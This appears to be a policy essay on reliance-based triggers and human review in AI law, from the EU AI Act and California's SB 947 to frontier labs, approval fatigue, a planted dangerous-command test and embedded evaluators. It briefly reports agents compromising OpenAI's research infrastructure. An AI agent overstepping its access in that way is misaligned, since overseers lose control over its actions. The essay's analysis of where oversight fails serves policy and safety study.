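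The amendment removes from the form the summary of why the developer considers the system exempt and the list of countries where the system is available. A developer must still identify which of the four conditions it relies on. A job applicants' group will be able to see that a company calls its CV software "preparatory", but not the reasoning behind the claim. National authorities can still request the full assessment, and the amendment lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain such documents through those authorities. The change saves developers very little work, since they must write the assessment anyway, and it removes the part most useful to an outside critic.

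The amendment also postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. One sale before the date also exempts later copies of the same type and model, so a developer could sell one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged product for years. This exemption is another notch, and it discourages redesign, including changes that would make the tool fairer.

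The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) are not binding, and they confirm that developers assess their own systems under the supervision of national authorities. But under the guidelines, a developer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. If its materials present a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended.

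Colorado's exclusion for general chatbots, by contrast, gives considerable weight to an acceptable use policy. The EU act also covers customers who ignore such a policy, since a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the developer's duties. An employer that configures a general chatbot to rank applicants might therefore have to meet the requirements for a hiring product, which few employers could do.

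The draft also covers developers that split a product into pieces. A résumé tool could consist of one program that extracts facts, one that summarises them and one that sorts the summaries, and its developer could describe each as preparatory. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission would assess the programs as a single system if their combined outputs materially influence a decision, and would treat AI agents that coordinate their actions the same way. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

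The presumption burdens developers of harmless tools in sensitive fields the most. A company that sells software for finding duplicate job applications must write an assessment and register the product, while a company that sells the same software for mailing lists does not have to. This burden is small compared with an audit, and it produces a document that somebody can check later.

### Standards for reviewers

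Legislators can keep the same trigger but define review more strictly, as California and Colorado have done in different ways. The effect depends on whether review exempts an organisation from other duties or is itself a duty.

In the earlier cost comparison, meaningful review is cheaper than compliance only below 6,000 decisions a year. If a stricter standard raised review time from 15 to 20 minutes per case, that limit would fall to 4,500. An organisation with 5,000 decisions would stop reviewing them meaningfully and send notices instead. A stricter standard inside an exemption can therefore reduce meaningful review, although it also makes poor review harder to defend.

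Where review is a duty, a higher standard has no such effect, but it is still easy to satisfy on paper. A legislator could instead require a result, for example that reviewers catch at least half of the errors an outside auditor plants in their queue. The lender in the earlier example would fail this test, because its reviewers caught only 36 per cent.

A performance standard like this would add testing costs and create disputes over which errors are fair to plant. A regulator might have to exempt small employers, which have too few cases for a reliable test, or pool their reviewers. An organisation could also pass by teaching reviewers to distrust every output, unless the test also counted the correct outputs they rejected.

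### Independent evidence in California's dismissal bills

A reviewer who has only the software's output and the data behind it may be unable to find an error. California legislators tried to solve this problem for workers facing dismissal by requiring evidence from other sources.

Their first attempt, Senate Bill 7 of 2025, passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The trade publication HR Dive quotes his objection that the bill imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced Senate Bill 947 in February 2026. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), the new bill dropped the requirement to notify workers before using such a system and kept only the requirement to notify them after the decision.

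The bill then became narrower as it moved through the legislature. The table follows the duty to have a person check the output.

| Version of SB 947 | When the duty applies | What the person must do | Can workers sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The output assists the decision | Investigate independently and gather supporting information | Yes |
| June 2026 | The employer primarily relies on the output | Investigate independently and gather supporting information | Yes |
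| Final, September 2026 | The employer primarily relies on the output | Corroborate the decision, possibly with the same data | No |

The first change appears in two analyses by the California Legislature. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed the workers' right to sue. A law firm's article on Mondaq explains that the June version covered independent contractors and required the notice to describe the corroborating evidence. The final law does neither. McNerney promised "independent verification" of AI outputs in the California State Senate's May announcement, *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), but only "verification" in its August announcement, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

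Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system (ADS) when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that primarily relies on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using either "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

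The word "or" removes most of the independence because it lets a manager corroborate an output by rereading the data behind it. Rereading can catch a mistake in how the software interpreted the data, but not a mistake in the data. Suppose a faulty warehouse scanner records 40 parcels an hour for a worker who moved 80, and software recommends her dismissal. A manager who rereads the scanner's log will find the same figure and corroborate the output. If the manager had to use another source, they might ask the worker's supervisor or count the parcels that left her station.

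Employers would prefer the final wording because it costs less to follow. If gathering separate evidence takes two hours per dismissal, an employer that dismisses 200 people a year would pay $16,000 at $40 an hour. Rereading the log for five minutes per dismissal would cost $667. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that someone will need to look at evaluations, files, peer reviews and interviews. That is good advice, but the law lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

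An employer has little reason to evade this check, which costs about $3 a case, when each violation carries a $500 penalty. It has more reason to avoid the notice, because an employer that primarily relied on the software must tell the dismissed worker so in writing, and her lawyer could use that admission in a discrimination claim. "Primarily relies" is a reliance trigger, so the employer can avoid the notice by concluding that the software was not the main reason for the dismissal.

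The law partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. But one part of the provision refers only to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits termination, apparently because legislators missed a phrase when they revised the bill. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone, although the same sentence of the provision mentions termination elsewhere and a court may well read the two parts together.

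Employers covered by California's privacy regulations can take a dismissal outside those regulations by adding a qualified reviewer. But adding one will no longer remove every duty, because Senate Bill 947 requires corroboration and a notice if the AI output was still the main reason for the dismissal.

Labour unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had sought that session, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the result but still listed human oversight among the things her organisation needs to "demand".

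### Graduated duties

A law can increase duties in steps as reliance on the AI output grows, so that an organisation saves less by moving just below a threshold. In the earlier example, full compliance costs $60,000, and using nominal review to avoid it pays as long as the chance of detection is below 11.7 per cent. Suppose the law instead has four tiers, with compliance costs of $5,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000. An organisation that belongs in the top tier but claims to be in the one below saves $20,000, less $1,667 for nominal review. With the same $500,000 fine, this pays only if the chance of detection is below about 3.7 per cent.

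The tiers are much less effective against large misstatements. If the same organisation falsely claims to belong in the lowest tier, it saves $53,333 after paying for nominal review, and the break-even chance of detection is 10.7 per cent, almost the same as before. Graduated duties therefore work best against organisations that lower their weights by a few percentage points, like the employer that lowered a score's weight from 40 to 35 per cent. A regulator should also find a large misstatement easier to prove than a small one, but only if some record of the weights exists.

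The lowest tier may matter most, because if every use of AI in a decision requires a notice and a short record of how the organisation used the output, the organisation can no longer avoid all duties by calling the output minor. Illinois comes close to this for notices. According to PYMNTS's *States Are Drawing a Hard Line on AI in the Workplace* (2026), the state has required employers since January to notify workers any time AI influences an employment decision. Researchers could count these notices, as they did in New York, to see whether employers comply more often when the trigger does not depend on how much weight a score carries.

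More tiers also mean more boundaries to define and argue about. A small business may spend more on legal advice about which tier applies than on complying with the duties.

### The case for keeping a reliance test

Newsom's objection to Senate Bill 7 has some merit. Suppose a program that finds duplicate applications saves an employer $10,000 a year. If a law imposed duties that cost $60,000 for every program that plays any part in hiring, the employer would stop using it, and applicants would gain nothing. An employer might also give up a ranking tool that is fairer than its recruiters. And people who receive a notice about every piece of software may stop reading the notices that matter.

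Reliance tests also make it possible to pass some laws. Senate Bill 947, the California bill that survived, requires fewer notices and has a narrower trigger than the bill the governor vetoed. A worker dismissed because of a faulty score is still better off with the weaker bill than with a stronger one that was vetoed.

These arguments are strongest against expensive duties. American lenders have given reasons for every kind of refusal since the 1970s without abandoning credit scores, because a statement of reasons costs little. Colorado's legislators kept a fairly broad trigger in 2026 but removed most of the expensive duties. Lawmakers can trade the breadth of a rule against the cost of its duties, so they need not choose between covering every spreadsheet and letting employers exempt themselves.

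The duplicate finder also shows that a law can exclude trivial tools without a test of how much recruiters relied on them. The EU act exempts it because of what the program does, which anyone with a copy can test. An employer's claim that a score counted for only 35 per cent cannot be tested this way. If legislators keep a reliance test for costly duties such as audits, they could require anyone claiming exemption to measure the output's influence on real decisions and keep the result. Organisations with small caseloads could not measure this reliably, so a test based on the tool's function would be more practical for them.

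## Carrying the lessons over to frontier AI models

A test based on what a tool does works for a program that only finds duplicate applications, but it works less well for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because one model can rank applicants, write software and run experiments. Legislators have mostly based duties for these models on facts about the model and the company that built it. Neither the developer nor its customers can escape such duties by adding a reviewer. How much people rely on a model's output still matters in developers' contracts with customers and wherever people supervise software agents, including inside the laboratories that build the models.

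### Laws based on computing power and company size

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and it imposes stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties in New York's RAISE Act also depend on computing power and company size.

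A company cannot lower these numbers by describing its work differently. Any threshold gives a developer some reason to stay just below it, but a developer at the frontier would have to train a smaller model to do so.

Senate Bill 53 mentions human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This phrase affects which risks a developer must assess, but not whether the act applies to the developer. Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally, however closely their staff supervise that use.

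Capability triggers can still change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, and greater use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Researchers apparently switched to work that the new restrictions did not cover. This is a reasonable result if the other models are less dangerous, and it did not require anyone to misdescribe anything.

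### Human review in developers' terms

Developers set their own conditions for relying on AI outputs in the policies that customers must accept. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), updated that October, prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas included education, housing, employment, credit, insurance and medicine. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* tells users of its ChatGPT agent not to automate decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement". California's privacy regulations use the same phrase but also specify what the reviewer must know and do, which OpenAI's clauses do not.

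These clauses make review a condition of using the product, so a customer gains little by calling the output one factor among several. But the customer can still save money by making the review as short as possible, as Cigna allegedly did when state law required a doctor to decide.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* requires "human-in-the-loop oversight" and disclosure of AI use in high-risk areas such as law, finance and employment, but only when outputs are "consumer-facing". According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies, a qualified professional must review the advice before consumers receive it. The requirement would clearly cover a service that gives tenants legal advice. It is less clear whether it covers an employer that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to rank applicants for its own recruiters. The employer could argue that only the recruiters see the ranking, although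 applicants could lose interviews because of it.

The wording of these policies can also have legal effects. Colorado's exclusion for general chatbots requires a policy that prohibits using their content in consequential decisions, so a policy that prohibits only unreviewed decisions may not be enough.

A developer can see very little of how a customer weighs an output. Suppose an employer sends a model 500 applications and asks for a score from 0 to 100 for each. The developer may be able to see the request and the scores, but the recruiter's review, the other criteria and the final choice are all in the employer's own systems. If the employer writes in the request that a recruiter will check every score, the developer has only the employer's word for it.

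OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor how customers use their models. OpenAI warns that customers who break its rules may lose access, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* assigns enforcement to a Safeguards Team. Monitoring works best when a customer asks the model for something forbidden. It works less well when a customer skips a required review, because the request looks the same either way.

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, had a similar problem when its duties depended on how banks used its scores. A model developer could require customers to keep records of their reviews and could inspect a sample, though some customers might switch to a competitor that required less. This comparison is based on the structure of the two businesses, not on evidence of what a developer's customers do.

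The developer can see more when the model also carries out the decision. If an agent scores an application and emails a rejection two seconds later, its log is good evidence that nobody reviewed the score.

### What happens when people approve an agent's actions

A software agent uses a model to carry out a task with many steps, such as reading files, running commands and changing code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Each request is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the agent cannot proceed without the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

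Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. As with any override rate, this figure alone proves little, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic also commissioned a version of the planted-error test described earlier. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks actions without asking the user.

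The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 per cent) and the automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent). The table shows how far the two sets of blocked commands overlapped.

| Who blocked the command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the automated check would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

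Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, so it had a commercial interest in human reviewers scoring poorly. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer protecting her employer's database might check more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

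Anthropic's data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

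Many users had already stopped reviewing each action. According to the same article, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users let the agent work more freely as they gained experience. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit preferences they already had.

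Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Instead of approving each action beforehand, they seem to have let the agent proceed and stepped in when something looked wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that interruptions are more common in complex tasks. These users may supervise the agent better than someone who approves every request, but the interruption rate does not show whether they catch the actions that matter.

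The number of requests limits how carefully a reviewer can check each one. Suppose a company's agents ask for approval 5,000 times a day and one person answers. In an eight-hour day, she has 5.8 seconds for each request. Giving each one a full minute would take 83 hours, the daily work of more than ten people. If 5 of the 5,000 actions are dangerous and she blocks 5 per cent of those, then over four days she blocks one dangerous action and approves 19.

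The company could have software select the 50 riskiest requests, which would give her almost ten minutes for each. But software would then decide the other 4,950, as it did for the 470 unread applicants in the earlier hiring example.

### When agents do a laboratory's research

AI laboratories use their own models as agents in developing the next ones, so each laboratory is both developer and deployer. A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed research tasks assigned by staff without human intervention. The share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79 per cent for monitoring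 training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

Better models may explain only part of the improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

These figures measure how often agents succeed without help, not how often people rely on the results unchecked. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 tasks and the agents complete 46 of them unaided. The success rate is 46 per cent whether she checks every line of the results or uses them all unread, but if she checks nothing, she won't know which 46 succeeded.

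Checking would take a large part of her day. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours. If checking takes a tenth as long as the agents' work, she would spend more than four and a half hours a day on it. This is only a rough estimate, because running time is a poor guide to how much output there is to check.

According to OpenAI's September report, people still choose what to research and which findings deserve more work, and they "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Some of its data support this. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

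By November, the boundary was less clear. Staff credited people with the ideas the interviewers had sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI.

"Decisive" is difficult to define in this work. Suppose a research team must choose between two ways of training a model. Agents write the code, run 40 experiments and summarise the results on one page. The team's leader reads the page carefully for an hour and chooses the second method.

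Under Europe's "solely automated" test, this would probably count as a human decision, since she has the authority and knowledge to choose differently. New York's test compares the weight given to an AI output with the weight given to other criteria, but here the agents supply the evidence on every criterion. The US Supreme Court's test in *Safeco* depends on what she would have decided without the output, and without the agents there would have been no experiments to consider. A mistake in the agents' code could still reverse her choice, and she would not find it by reading the summary.

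The reliance tests were designed for a score that is considered alongside other evidence, such as a recruiter's own reading of an application. When AI agents write most of the code and run the experiments, they produce the evidence itself, so a person can make the final decision carefully and still depend almost entirely on AI outputs. This is an inference from how the tests work, as no court has applied them to a laboratory's research.

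Anthropic measures its own reliance more directly. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic calculated the figure partly from Claude's own ratings, and OpenAI used an AI classifier in its September report to judge whether agents had succeeded. If a regulator asked either company how much it relied on AI, the answer would therefore depend on AI judgments.

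### A rule for outputs that take effect without review

Suppose a legislature required extra safeguards, such as outside testing and incident reports, whenever a frontier model's outputs take effect without human review. The rule would focus on unchecked work, which can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service used for training. The rule would also spare a company that uses a model only to draft text for its staff to edit.

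But the rule would give companies a reason to add people who approve actions without examining them. At $40 an hour and three seconds per request, approving 5,000 actions on each of 250 working days would cost about $42,000 a year. Spending a minute on each request would cost about $833,000. If the safeguards cost $250,000 and the fine is $500,000, the three-second approvals are the cheapest option until the chance of detection reaches about 42 per cent. The threshold in the earlier cost comparison was 11.7 per cent.

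There is direct evidence that such approvals would catch little, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even without an employer trying to save money. The prediction that AI companies would pay for nominal review to escape the rule rests on an analogy with Cigna and with the structure of the earlier cases. None of the frontier laws described above gives companies that choice.

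The rule might also discourage better checks. In Anthropic's data, an action that a tired user approves is more likely to be harmful than one that passes the automated check, yet the rule would burden only the actions that pass the automated check. Legislators should be cautious about relying on one company's figures, but the same problem would arise with any automated check that outperforms hurried people.

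Deciding when an output takes effect is also difficult. Agent-written code could take effect when it runs in a test, when it becomes part of the laboratory's software, or when customers receive a model that depends on it. A laboratory that chose the last definition could say that a person reviews everything, because people decide whether to release each model. Binns and Veale found the same ambiguity in Article 22.

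This rule would be easier to enforce than New York's hiring law because software can record what an agent did, when it asked for approval and how quickly someone answered, but not what a recruiter was thinking. If the law required companies to keep these logs, a regulator could use them to identify batches of three-second approvals.

However, the rule might make companies less willing to run tests. Anthropic now has a reason to show that people review permission requests badly, because the finding supports its product. Under the hypothetical rule, the same finding would undermine the exemption of every customer that relied on manual approval, so a developer might prefer not to look for it. This prediction is also based on an analogy, in this case with employers who have reason not to calculate the effective weight of a score.

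A rule based on what an action could damage would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic still recommends that people review "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure". Its users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. But they may reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety, so the higher rate is not evidence that they catch more dangerous proposals.

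### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators might be able to observe how much staff rely on AI by reading the agents' logs, asking the companies' researchers what they checked and comparing their answers with the records. In New York, by contrast, researchers had to infer employers' behaviour from what those employers posted on their websites.

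Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would receive employee-like access. The team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

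The table compares four of the arrangements, including Anthropic's agreement in September with the consulting company Accenture.

| Evaluator | Laboratory | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people with employee-like access |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
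| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, including during internal use | Six people for four months, with limits on access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |

Apollo Research argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), because evaluators who test only a finished model cannot see how the company used earlier versions internally or whether its monitoring covered every use. The same argument applies to reliance, which depends on the company as well as the model.

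METR's first results show what access can reveal. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa compares the public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) and found that the private one put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

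This is the closest example in frontier AI to the self-classification in the earlier cases. Anthropic judged that it was below a threshold it was close to, and an outsider who saw the private evidence was less sure. The disagreement does not show that Anthropic acted in bad faith, since the evidence was uncertain. The threshold was also not strictly a reliance trigger, although research speeds up only if staff use the models.

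The public still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. For that assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a wider power than the one it described in October. METR was at least allowed to report that the removals had happened. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

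OpenAI is giving evaluators less than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Transluce's work is limited to reviewing one set of internal tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so its staff may learn little about how researchers use agents' output.

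Funding is another weakness. New York's bias auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. Anthropic likewise pays its own evaluator, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

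The announced projects concentrate on how models behave, how well safeguards work and how fast research is moving. None is mainly a study of how carefully staff review agents' work. Evaluators with enough access could do such a study by selecting a few hundred results that researchers had accepted and checking what each researcher examined before accepting them. They could also plant errors, with the company's consent. Six people could manage a sample of that size, and the study would give a regulator its first independent estimate of how often a laboratory's human review is nominal.
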